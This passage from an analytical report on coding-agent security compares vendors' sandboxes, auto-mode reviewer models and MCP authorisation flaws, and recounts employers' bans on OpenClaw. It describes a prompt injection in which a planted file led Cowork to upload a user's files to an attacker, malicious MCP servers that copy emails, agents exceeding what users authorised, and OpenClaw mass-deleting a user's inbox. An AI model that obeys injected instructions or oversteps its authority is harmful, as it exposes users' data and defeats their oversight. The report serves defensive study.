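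Some files inside the project need protection too. Codex can't write to the folder where Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps its records. The code editor Zed has the same rule for its own agent, because an agent that could write there could plant a script for Git to run later, outside the sandbox. GitHub Copilot's sandbox leaves that folder writable, which is more convenient because an agent has to write there to save its changes in Git.

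Products also differ in what a sandboxed command can read. Codex and Cursor let it read almost any file the user can, much as Internet Explorer's protected mode did in 2006, and rely on network limits to keep the contents on the machine. Copilot's sandbox blocks most of the user's home folder but allows internet access by default, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. A malicious command in Copilot's sandbox could therefore send the project's source code to an outsider but probably couldn't open the cloud passwords in the home folder. In Codex's sandbox, it could open the passwords but couldn't send them anywhere until the user allowed network access.

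These boundaries mostly apply to shell commands. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and have separate permission checks, as Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover all of its built-in tools either.

### Ways around the boundary

Attackers can steal data through an address that a sandbox approves. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic then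 made the proxy reject any request to Anthropic's servers that doesn't carry the session's own credentials.

Other lists of approved addresses may have the same weakness. Cursor's built-in list, for instance, includes GitHub and cloud services run by Google and Cloudflare, where an attacker can also open an account.

Claude Code also had flaws that let attackers run code before any boundary was in place and before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, an attacker could put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code would run it when opening the project, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read those settings only after the user agrees.

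### Sandboxes and virtual machines

A virtual machine is a stronger boundary because it imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system and files. Anthropic chose one for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has shared, and the user's passwords stay outside it.

The virtual machine also made exceptions harder to get. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can get a command run without restrictions. Cowork's first version had no program that could exempt commands this way.

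Cowork's virtual machine was less reliable than Claude Code's sandbox, though. The sandbox adds little delay, while Cowork had to start a whole virtual machine, and any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine so that it could help the user fix such failures. Only the code that the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic also moved out local MCP servers, the programs that connect Cowork to other tools, partly because some of them need to work with software on the user's computer.

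OpenAI considered Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, Windows Sandbox, for Codex. Wiesen's team rejected it because Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools, and because the home edition of Windows doesn't include it. Windows also has a lighter sandbox for individual applications, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may start almost any program on the machine.

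The team therefore built its own sandbox. To limit writing, it used Windows security tokens, as Chrome's sandbox does. Before a command can change a file, Windows checks that both the user and the sandbox have permission. Blocking the network was harder. The first version changed settings that many programs check before going online, to send their traffic to a dead address. A program that ignored those settings, as a malicious one would, could still connect.

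The final version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all of that account's outgoing traffic. Setup requires an administrator's permission, which the team had hoped to avoid. Developers who don't control their own work computers may need their IT department's help to use the safer version.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, argues in *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* that sandboxing individual processes is the wrong approach. It says these sandboxes cover the agent but not the environment the agent works in, so the agent keeps needing access to the real machine for basic tasks such as installing packages. In a separate environment, the agent can install any package. But someone has to set up that environment, and it may lack the developer's usual tools and settings.

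### What each company shipped

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 and left it off by default. Cursor introduced one with version 2.0, at first only for individual subscribers on Macs, as its *Agent Sandboxing* announced. By 18 February 2026, when Cursor published an account of how it worked, the sandbox also ran on Linux and Windows. Version 2.5 let users choose which internet domains sandboxed commands could reach.

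The January 2026 release of GitHub Copilot for Visual Studio Code included an experimental sandbox for shell commands on macOS and Linux (GitHub, 2026). On 2 June GitHub released a public preview of local sandboxes for Copilot on macOS, Linux and Windows, using isolation technology from its parent company, Microsoft. The standard Copilot subscription includes them. In September GitHub began letting administrators control the sandbox centrally in JetBrains editors, also as a preview.

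The day after the June preview, GitHub announced a change that loosened the sandbox in Visual Studio Code. When a sandboxed command needed the network, the editor would automatically retry it with broader network access, while keeping the limits on files. Developers would see fewer failed commands, but the network limit would offer little protection against data theft because the editor would relax it whenever a command needed the network.

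OpenAI described its finished Windows sandbox on 13 May 2026, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). The sandbox gives Windows users the same strict defaults that other Codex users get.

Google has been the most permissive of the five. Users of Gemini CLI have to turn the sandbox on, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* states that the default version on Macs allows network access. Antigravity, Google's newer coding product, also launched with its sandbox off. According to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, the settings for company administrators also leave the sandbox off by default and let the agent run commands without asking for approval.

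The makers' documentation gives the following picture:

| Product | Where the sandbox is available | On by default | Whether administrators can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | macOS, Linux, Windows | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | macOS, Linux, Windows through a Linux layer | No | Yes |
| Cursor | macOS, Linux, Windows through a Linux layer | Yes | Yes, on Enterprise plans |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | macOS, Linux, recent versions of Windows 11 | No | Yes, with a separate setting to stop users bypassing it |
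| Google Antigravity | macOS at launch | No | Yes |

Smaller companies are split too. Zed turns its sandbox on by default. Cognition lets users of the command-line version of its agent, Devin, choose whether to use the sandbox, unless an administrator requires it.

### Whether fewer prompts explain the spread

Anthropic argued that a sandbox would make developers safer and interrupt them less. Claude can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, which cut approval prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts to approve, developers might read the ones they still get.

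Cursor also wanted to reduce interruptions without lowering security, and had noticed that users were approving very broad commands in advance. It later reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Individual subscribers got the sandbox before companies did, which suggests that corporate security teams were not the main source of demand. Some developers built their own sandboxes so that agents could run safely with fewer interruptions. The creator of *Agent Safehouse*, a sandbox for Macs, wanted to "run all agents on full-auto, in peace".

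As with Chrome's sandbox, users could get security along with a benefit they would notice, in this case fewer permission prompts. That probably isn't enough, since Anthropic measured the 84% reduction in prompts itself and still leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

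Some users have found sandboxes a hindrance. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a Cursor forum thread, one developer complained that sandbox failures confused the model and that he always got an approval prompt anyway. He mostly used the terminal for cloud tools and integration tests, which need access beyond the project folder, and called the sandbox "a useless obstacle" for that work. A Cursor employee replied that agents also often edit files through shell commands, and that the sandbox limits the damage when the model makes a mistake. The blogger DeepakNess turned off Antigravity's sandbox because he kept being prompted to run the same command to repair file permissions.

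Other developers keep the sandbox but loosen its restrictions. The web developers at makandra needed Claude Code to reach a local database to run their tests. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox* tells colleagues to open all of the machine's local sockets, the channels through which programs on one computer talk to each other, because the sandbox couldn't open only the one they needed. The company considered the risk acceptable. A survey would count its developers as sandbox users, although their sandbox is considerably weaker than the one Anthropic designed.

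The 84% figure also compares using the sandbox with answering every prompt. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. A sandbox can't save users in those sessions any interruptions, and they would notice it only when it blocked something.

Anthropic then found another way to remove approval prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's first tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user had authorized, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

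Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers on 14 August 2026, and stopped charging them for the extra computing it uses. It had good evidence that this was safer than relying on tired users. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where the testers had caught 13.6%. Anthropic also strengthened auto mode after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, which reduced its miss rate on Apollo's deliberately difficult attacks from 12% to 7%.

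Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

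Auto mode gives developers most of the convenience that was supposed to sell the sandbox, with much less configuration, but it doesn't give them a fixed boundary. A reviewer that misses 7% of attacks would eventually let a persistent attacker through, while a network limit blocks an unapproved address every time. Anthropic still recommended an isolated environment when it first released auto mode, but subscribers who got auto mode by default in August didn't get the sandbox with it.

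OpenAI combined sandboxing with automatic review. Codex can also send requests to a reviewing model, but only when a command needs to leave the sandbox or take another action that would normally require approval. Ordinary commands run inside the sandbox without review. Automatic review therefore makes Codex's sandbox less annoying to use, whereas in Claude Code it gives users who mainly want fewer prompts less reason to use the sandbox.

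The joint benefit therefore does more to explain why companies built sandboxes than which companies turned them on. Existing habits may explain some of the difference, since Claude Code's users had built their work around an agent with few restrictions, much as Firefox's users had come to rely on add-ons. But Cursor also had existing users, and it still turned its sandbox on.

### Shared code and outside suppliers

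Anthropic published the code for its sandbox so that anyone could inspect it, and encouraged other AI companies to use it. Much of the underlying technology was already publicly available. Claude Code, Codex and Zed all use Seatbelt, the sandboxing system built into macOS, and an open-source tool called Bubblewrap on Linux. Apple's own applications and Chrome also use Seatbelt. Windows had no equivalent suited to coding agents, so OpenAI had to build much of its Windows sandbox itself, and several competitors ask Windows users to install a Linux layer.

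Sharing is probably most useful for the parts each company would otherwise write alone. In Anthropic's experience, the standard components held up, but the proxy it had written for Cowork let the attacker's upload through. If more companies used the same proxy, more people would look for flaws in it, although any flaw they missed would affect all of those companies, as with browsers built on Chromium.

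Customers can also buy or download a sandbox separately. Docker Sandboxes runs agents from several companies and keeps their login credentials outside the sandbox. It starts Cursor with approval prompts off, on the assumption that the sandbox makes them unnecessary. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell runs Claude Code or Codex unmodified, and NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) advertises a two-command setup. The cloud company Vercel offers a small virtual machine for each request to Cursor's cloud agents, but only to customers on Cursor's Enterprise plan.

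These products make the choice of sandbox less dependent on the choice of agent, so a developer who prefers Claude Code but wants a stricter boundary no longer has to switch agents. Combining products can cause problems, though, because an agent's own sandbox may need operating-system features that a container doesn't provide. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the agent's sandbox may then turn itself off without notifying the user.

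By November 2026, there were enough third-party sandboxes that buyers needed a guide. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski, compared Docker Sandboxes, OpenShell, nono and Microsandbox. Choosing between them is hard because makers rarely document sandboxes thoroughly enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained. He praised Anthropic's account of its own designs as an exception.

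### How many people use them

No maker appears to publish the share of sessions that run inside a sandbox. Anthropic's count of sessions that start with the prompts off comes closest, but some of those may run in a container or virtual machine, where turning the prompts off is reasonable. Most Codex and Cursor sessions probably use the sandbox, since it is on by default, but the share of commands that run inside it could be much lower. When a sandboxed command fails in Cursor, the user can reduce future interruptions by adding it to a list of commands that always run without restrictions.

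Employers can measure sandbox use better than the public can. Codex can log the sandbox setting for each conversation, so a company could count how many of its developers work without a sandbox. OpenAI leaves this logging off by default. Turning it on would hardly inconvenience developers, but their employer would have to store and protect records of their work.

### What remains optional

Even in products with a sandbox, users or administrators have to turn on many of the stricter protections, and most would interrupt someone's work. Blocking the internet in Copilot's sandbox would make package installations fail until the developer approved the necessary sites. If an employer required a working sandbox for Claude Code to start, a developer with a missing component would have to install it first. If an employer stopped its staff from running commands outside the sandbox, a programmer in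 makandra's position would have to ask an administrator for access to a test database.

Limiting what Codex and Cursor can read would protect passwords even after the user allowed network access. But many development tools keep their settings in the home folder, and these tools would fail until someone worked out which files each one needed.

Copilot can avoid some of this trouble by keeping real credentials outside the sandbox, as the web version of Claude Code does. A proxy then adds them only to requests to approved sites. Copilot does this by default for GitHub logins. For other services, the user has to list each credential and the sites that may receive it, and some tools reject the proxy's certificate and stop working. If the user then lets the command run outside the sandbox, the command may get the real credentials and can send them anywhere.

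## Security in shared protocols, from HTTPS to MCP

Besides running commands on the developer's machine, coding agents connect to outside services, such as a company's email or error tracker. Those connections follow a protocol, a shared set of rules for how programs exchange data. OpenAI could turn on Codex's sandbox on its own, but a protocol becomes safer only when the programs at both ends of a connection adopt the safer rules, and different organisations usually run those programs.

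One authority could once force everyone on a network to change protocols, but nobody has that power over today's internet. The US Department of Defense funded ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET's managers permanently disabled its original protocol, so everyone had to use TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares that history with the protocols now emerging for AI agents.

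Suppose 100 companies exchange data through a protocol. A safer version costs each company $6,000 to install and is worth $100 to that company for every other company that installs it. If all 100 install it, each gains $9,900, for a net gain of $3,900. But the first company to install it spends $6,000 and gains nothing, and installing it isn't profitable until 61 others have done so. The network effects that make a shared protocol useful may therefore lead all 100 to wait.

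A free tool that cut the cost of moving to $500 would help, because a company would then need only six others to have moved for its own move to pay off. A government could also require 61 of the companies to move, and the other 39 would follow because moving would then pay off for them too. In the meantime, companies that have moved must keep the old version running to exchange data with the rest, and attackers can still target it.

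### Why HTTPS took two decades

The internet's first users were mostly academics who trusted one another, and its designers did not make security a priority. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, still had no encryption when it became a published standard in 1996. Anyone on the route between a visitor and a website, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, could read or change the pages.

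HTTPS adds encryption in three steps:

1. The website sends the browser a certificate, in which an organisation that the browser trusts vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to that site.
2. The browser checks the certificate.
3. The browser and the website agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send afterwards.

The standard for HTTPS was complete by 2000. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. Bucknall and colleagues take those figures from *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and other engineers at Google, Cisco and Mozilla. For years, websites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry required it.

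HTTPS should have been easier to adopt than the protocol in the 100-company example. Browsers already supported it, so a website could switch alone and protect its visitors at once. But certificates cost money, and even people with technical knowledge found them hard to install. Much of the harm from eavesdropping fell on visitors, while the website's owner paid for the certificate. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, likewise blamed technical complexity and adverse economic incentives for slow adoption.

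Some website owners also had to consider visitors who couldn't connect over HTTPS. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017) used online advertisements to collect 3.3 million observations in late 2016. Only a small proportion of users failed to connect over HTTPS, but a site that dropped HTTP would have lost them.

### Certificates, warnings and a mandate

Let's Encrypt removed most of the expense and work of getting a certificate by issuing certificates free and automatically. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt tells it to place a particular file at the site's address. If Let's Encrypt can fetch that file, it concludes that the program controls the site and issues the certificate. The program can renew the certificate the same way, so the owner doesn't have to remember to do it.

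Browser makers gave website owners a new incentive to encrypt. An unencrypted page had looked like any other, so most visitors had no reason to complain. Once browsers warned people that a site was not secure, its owner risked losing visitors, even if eavesdropping had never caused the owner any trouble. A few browser makers could put this pressure on millions of websites without anyone's agreement.

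The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, whatever their managers thought of the cost. But federal sites are a small part of the web, and encrypting one of them does not make encryption more valuable to a shop or a newspaper. The mandate therefore couldn't set off a chain reaction like the one in the 100-company example, though it may have made HTTPS look more normal.

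Bucknall and colleagues credit all three changes. The changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but the dates suggest that free certificates and the federal mandate didn't work quickly by themselves. Half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default when Let's Encrypt was a year old and the federal deadline had passed.

By April 2018, most of the pages people visited used HTTPS, although only a minority of sites supported it, according to Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018). A few popular sites account for much of the web's traffic and can afford engineers. Free certificates probably mattered most to the many small sites without that money.

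Other internet protocols have spread slowly too. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, lets computers detect forged answers when they look up a website's address, and its adoption is still below 10%. RPKI, which helps networks reject false claims about where to send traffic, only recently reached 50% coverage. Both resemble the 100-company example more closely than HTTPS does, because signing records achieves little until other networks check them. IPv6, a 1998 standard, reaches about 50% of users, but it is weaker evidence about security because its main purpose is to provide far more internet addresses than its predecessor.

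### Consent and authorisation in MCP

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and tool. To let an agent read reports from an error tracker, for example, a developer connects it to an MCP server, a small program that offers the tracker's functions in a standard form. The server can run on the developer's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is called the host.

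By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month, a fourfold increase that year. Automated systems can download the same kit many times, however.

The launch version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), required users to consent to and understand all access to their data and every operation. The current draft keeps that rule but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" (Model Context Protocol), so the host has to ask for consent, usually with the kind of approval prompt that Claude Code's users had tired of.

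Consent can also cover more than the user intended. The security company OX Security tested Claude Code with an older, small model and a malicious server. The user let the server read a harmless file and chose "always allow", and the server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that this was the documented behaviour. In another case, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

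A remote server also has to verify who is connecting to it. MCP had no rules for this until March 2025, when Model Context Protocol (2025) added authorisation based on OAuth, a common standard that lets an application use someone's account without receiving their password. The user logs in with the service and approves the application. The service then sends the application a temporary code, which the application exchanges for a token that it includes with each request. Authorisation was optional, but developers who added it had to follow OAuth.

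First, the service has to identify the application making the request. MCP's designers recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself with a server it has never used before. They reasoned that hosts can't identify every server in advance and that registering by hand would discourage users. But MCP server developers then had to decide which registrations to accept, and many lacked the expertise to do so safely.

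A June 2025 revision of MCP tied each token to a particular server, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for another. In November 2025 MCP changed its preferred registration method to one in which an application's developer publishes a description at a web address for the server to read. Servers could keep using dynamic registration for compatibility. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) states that authorisation remained optional.

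In July 2026 MCP deprecated dynamic registration, meaning that new software shouldn't use it and existing software should move away from it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) sets 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a version without it, so MCP will have supported dynamic registration for at least 20 months after choosing a better method. A new version of the standard also doesn't update existing servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers built in MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions the specification has since dropped.

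### What researchers found on real servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found a flaw in dynamic registration on 115 of the 119 servers tested (96.6%). The researchers had selected all 119 partly because they supported dynamic registration.

The researchers began with 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and the remaining 2,428 used OAuth. Of those, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict corporate access controls, which may well have been among the better protected. The 96.6% figure is alarming for servers that let strangers register, but it can't be applied to all MCP servers, or even to all those that use OAuth.

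The same caution applies to the servers without authentication. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was an internal server that its owner had mistakenly left open, and anyone who could connect to it could search more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reported that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample. Some servers without OAuth may still require a key. *Exposed by Design* also found that 41.6% of servers came or went within three days, which fits developers' experiments better than established services. Both studies show that many people put MCP servers on the internet without using the protections in the specification, but neither can show how much sensitive data sits behind weak authentication.

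A large organisation can protect itself without waiting for all these servers to improve. Microsoft recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway that rejects any without valid credentials and raises an alert if a tool's description changes. But individual developers rarely have a gateway, and a server that began copying emails without changing the tool's description might not trigger the alert.

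### Who should pay for the safeguard

In April 2026 OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about how local MCP servers should be started. The host runs a command from its settings, and MCP's official software kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it. OX wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits to servers described in a published manifest or to commands on an approved list. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that a single change would protect every project built on the kits.

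Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and leaving the checking to the developers who use the kits. It had a reasonable case, because a local server is a program the user has chosen to run, and a malicious one can do damage however it starts. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* makes the same point and states that the connection to a local server "is not a sandbox".

OX, which sells a product that detects the problem, also understated the burden of its remedy. Anthropic would have written the change once, but thousands of other developers would have had to adapt to it. Existing local servers would no longer have started until their authors published manifests, and every host would have had to enforce those manifests.

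If the kits are left alone, each developer who builds on them must learn about the risk and add a check for it. Only three of the ten products in OX's published list had been patched against it. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, other host makers answered much as Anthropic did. Cursor said that the user must accept any change to the settings. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* proposes a similar rule for one-click installation, requiring the host to show the user the exact command first. The last safeguard is then a user reading an approval prompt, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment had approved a dangerous command.

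A long transition might have made OX's proposal practical, since developers could have added manifests as they updated their servers. Developers got at least a year to move away from MCP's dynamic registration. But in April 2026 MCP had no formal policy for removing features, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, and it didn't get one until the July revision.

### Who can change MCP

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Eight companies, the most the Agentic AI Foundation's charter allows, hold its highest tier of membership: Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, while members of the next tier share a single seat.

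Two lead maintainers have the final say over MCP, and they hold their positions for life. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains HTTP and most other internet protocols, lets anyone take part. Its leaders are appointed by a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors, and contributors can start a process to remove them. Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could block a security feature that didn't suit their employers, though they don't claim this has happened.

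They also acknowledge that concentrated control could help security, because a few people can push a change through. The IETF's record partly supports that view. HTTPS and DNSSEC both came out of its open process but spread slowly, because adoption was up to website owners and network operators, whom the IETF doesn't control. More open governance might produce better rules for MCP, but server owners would still have to adopt them.

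### Whether early neglect will be expensive

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP will become harder to secure as it grows. Each new server is another that someone must update when the protocol changes, and until they do, hosts have a reason to keep supporting the less secure method. Dynamic registration is their best example. They admit they have not shown that MCP already has a "security deficit" of the kind the internet built up, and have argued only that the conditions for one exist.

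They go further and suggest that agent protocols could face difficulties at least as great as the internet's. MCP's record so far doesn't support this. In July 2026 its maintainers removed the sessions that earlier versions relied on, which broke existing software, and released updated kits for four programming languages the same day (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The internet's protocols have rarely changed that fast. However, publishing a new version is easier than getting servers to adopt it, and adoption matters more. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) also relayed a warning from Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, that the revision makes developers and platform operators responsible for more of the security.

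The history of HTTPS suggests some remedies. Someone could offer free, automated checks of MCP servers, as Let's Encrypt offered free, automated certificates. MCP's development kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to a server that hasn't passed the checks, and governments or large companies could require the checks for important systems. The warnings look promising because a few hosts account for most developers' use of coding agents, so the makers of those hosts could put pressure on server owners as browser makers did. But first someone has to define the checks, and MCP's official registry has put off scanning servers' source code until a later version. If there were too many warnings, users would also soon stop reading them, as they do with approval prompts.

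Some weaknesses lie in the models, and no change to MCP can remove them. A malicious server can put instructions in a tool's description, and the agent may follow them even if the connection is authorised. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with phishing, in which a criminal tricks a person without breaking the email protocol. People's susceptibility to fraud changes little, but developers update models every few months. An update can make agents much harder to fool, or introduce a weakness that the protocol's designers never considered.

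A model developer can make that improvement alone, and its customers can benefit without coordinating with anyone. The improvement would not have protected the 5,000 customer records that Zhou and colleagues found, because anyone could have read them without an agent.

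## What buyers of coding agents ask for and can check

Tool makers and server owners would have more reason to add protections if buyers insisted on them. An individual developer can install an agent in a few minutes and decide alone how much access to give it, whereas an employer has customers' data to lose and a security team that can forbid the product.

### The appeal of an agent without limits

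OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on other people's machines, is free and open-source. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025. It can send emails, read messages, book restaurants and run commands. It also decides when to use its skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and scripts for one kind of task.

OpenClaw collected 250,000 stars on GitHub in 60 days, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026). A star is a bookmark, so the figure measures interest better than use. That interest came despite strong warnings from the two security experts Goldman interviewed for *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026). One advised people to handle OpenClaw like a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab, and the other thought the average user might want to stay away.

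Both experts attributed OpenClaw's danger and its appeal to how much it is allowed to do. Ben Seri of Zafran Security said that "the only rule is that it has no rules", and Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that more access makes such systems both more interesting and more dangerous. This makes security harder to offer than it was in Chrome, whose sandbox took away almost nothing that users would miss. OpenClaw would be safer without access to the user's email, but many people install it to deal with their email.

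Much of the harm falls on these users themselves, so externalities don't explain their choices very well. Palazzolo recounts in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that OpenClaw began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue presumably understood the risks better than most people. Some users surely underestimated them, but others must have decided that the agent was worth the risk.

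Sellers soon offered safer versions, mostly to employers. Palazzolo expected a wave of "enterprise-ready" products from Nvidia and several startups. One seller, grith, cited the corporate bans on OpenClaw in its advertising, arguing that companies had no option besides banning agents or allowing them. Its product checks every file an agent reads, every command and every network request, then blocks dangerous actions and holds ambiguous ones for review. If many actions are ambiguous, reviewers could tire of them, as Claude Code's users tired of approval prompts.

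The sellers evidently expected employers to pay for restrictions. But hobbyists may not have wanted a restricted version of OpenClaw, even a free one, since the lack of restrictions had attracted them to it.

### Bans at work

Employers reacted within days. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes interviews from WIRED. Jason Grad, who runs the proxy company Massive, warned his 20 employees on 26 January 2026 to keep OpenClaw off company hardware, before any of them had installed it. At Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, an employee suggested OpenClaw on an internal channel on 29 January, and the president quickly banned it.

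A Meta executive, speaking anonymously, said he had told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The interview is evidence only of a rule for that team, though headlines reported a ban by Meta, and Adversa AI lists Meta, Google and the Korean company Naver as having banned the agent from their networks. In China, government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

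A ban makes sense for a buyer who can't judge quality. Grad described his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second", and Massive gave up very little by refusing a free product. In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones may also end up buying none.

A week after the ban, Valere let its research team investigate OpenClaw by running it on an old computer. The team recommended limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel, but concluded that users have to accept that the agent can be tricked. Guy Pistone, Valere's chief executive, gave a team 60 days to find adequate safeguards and said that whoever made OpenClaw secure for businesses would "have a winner". Pistone clearly saw demand for a secure version, although he hadn't yet offered to pay anyone for one.

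Bans and lists of approved tools work only if the employer knows what its staff are running. Help Net Security's *AI is rewriting how software is built and secured* describes a survey in which 97% of organisations used or were piloting AI coding assistants, but only 19% could fully see where and how they used AI. The survey also found employees using unapproved tools, so an employer that has banned OpenClaw may still have it on its laptops.

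### What security chiefs tell surveys

Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026) reports that nine in ten security leaders have concerns about AI-generated code. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 100 IT security leaders in Britain and the United States over four days in May 2026. The survey counted anyone who named at least one risk as concerned, which is an easy standard to meet. The most common top concern was insecure coding patterns, chosen by only 29%.

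Salt asked in its survey about flaws in the code that AI writes, whereas a sandbox limits what the agent can do to the machine while writing it. A security chief could be worried about the first problem and never have considered the second. Salt also found that 38% of respondents relied mainly on people to review AI-generated code, which it presents as a dangerous weakness. With a random sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 48%.

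Goldman reports a survey of 1,200 security professionals by Ivanti, an IT and security software company, in which 77% were at least somewhat comfortable letting autonomous AI act without human oversight. Adopting AI agents was a priority for 87% of security teams. Docker's *Securing the Software Supply Chain in the Age of AI* reports more concern. The research firm Omdia surveyed 400 IT, security and software professionals in North America for it, and 40% ranked AI technology as the top risk to their software.

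A person can rank AI as the top risk and still make adopting it a priority, so these answers are consistent. But Salt, Ivanti and Docker all sell products for managing such risks, and nobody had to give up a tool or spend money to give these answers.

Questions about what companies have done are more informative. In a survey by Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, 34% of respondents said AI wrote more than 60% of their code, but only 18% had policies governing its use. The survey also found that 81% of organisations knowingly shipped vulnerable code. Some of those flaws were probably minor, and a company may reasonably release a product before fixing every one. But companies that knowingly ship vulnerable code under business pressure may also accept an agent with weak protections if it helps them finish sooner.

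### Controls sold to employers

Individual developers can get many of the same technical protections as large companies, including the sandboxes in Copilot and Cursor. In Cursor, only Enterprise customers can make the sandbox compulsory.

A compulsory setting adds little for a developer who works alone, because the same person would choose it and could remove it. It matters more to a freelancer's client, who has to trust that the freelancer left the sandbox on. It also matters to a small company on a cheaper plan, which can write a rule requiring the sandbox but can't stop a programmer from turning it off.

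Suppose a plan with administrator controls costs a company with ten developers an extra $20 per person a month, or $2,400 a year. If the controls reduce the yearly chance of a serious breach by one percentage point, they are worth buying when a breach would cost the company more than $240,000. But if two thirds of the harm would fall on its customers, the company would buy the controls only when the total harm exceeded $720,000. When the total harm is between those two amounts, the controls are worth their price to society but not to the company.

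Charging extra for these controls is a sensible way to earn more from large customers, and it does less damage than charging extra for the sandbox itself would. But small software companies can have many users, so the buyers least likely to get compulsory settings may still put many other people at risk.

### What a success rate means

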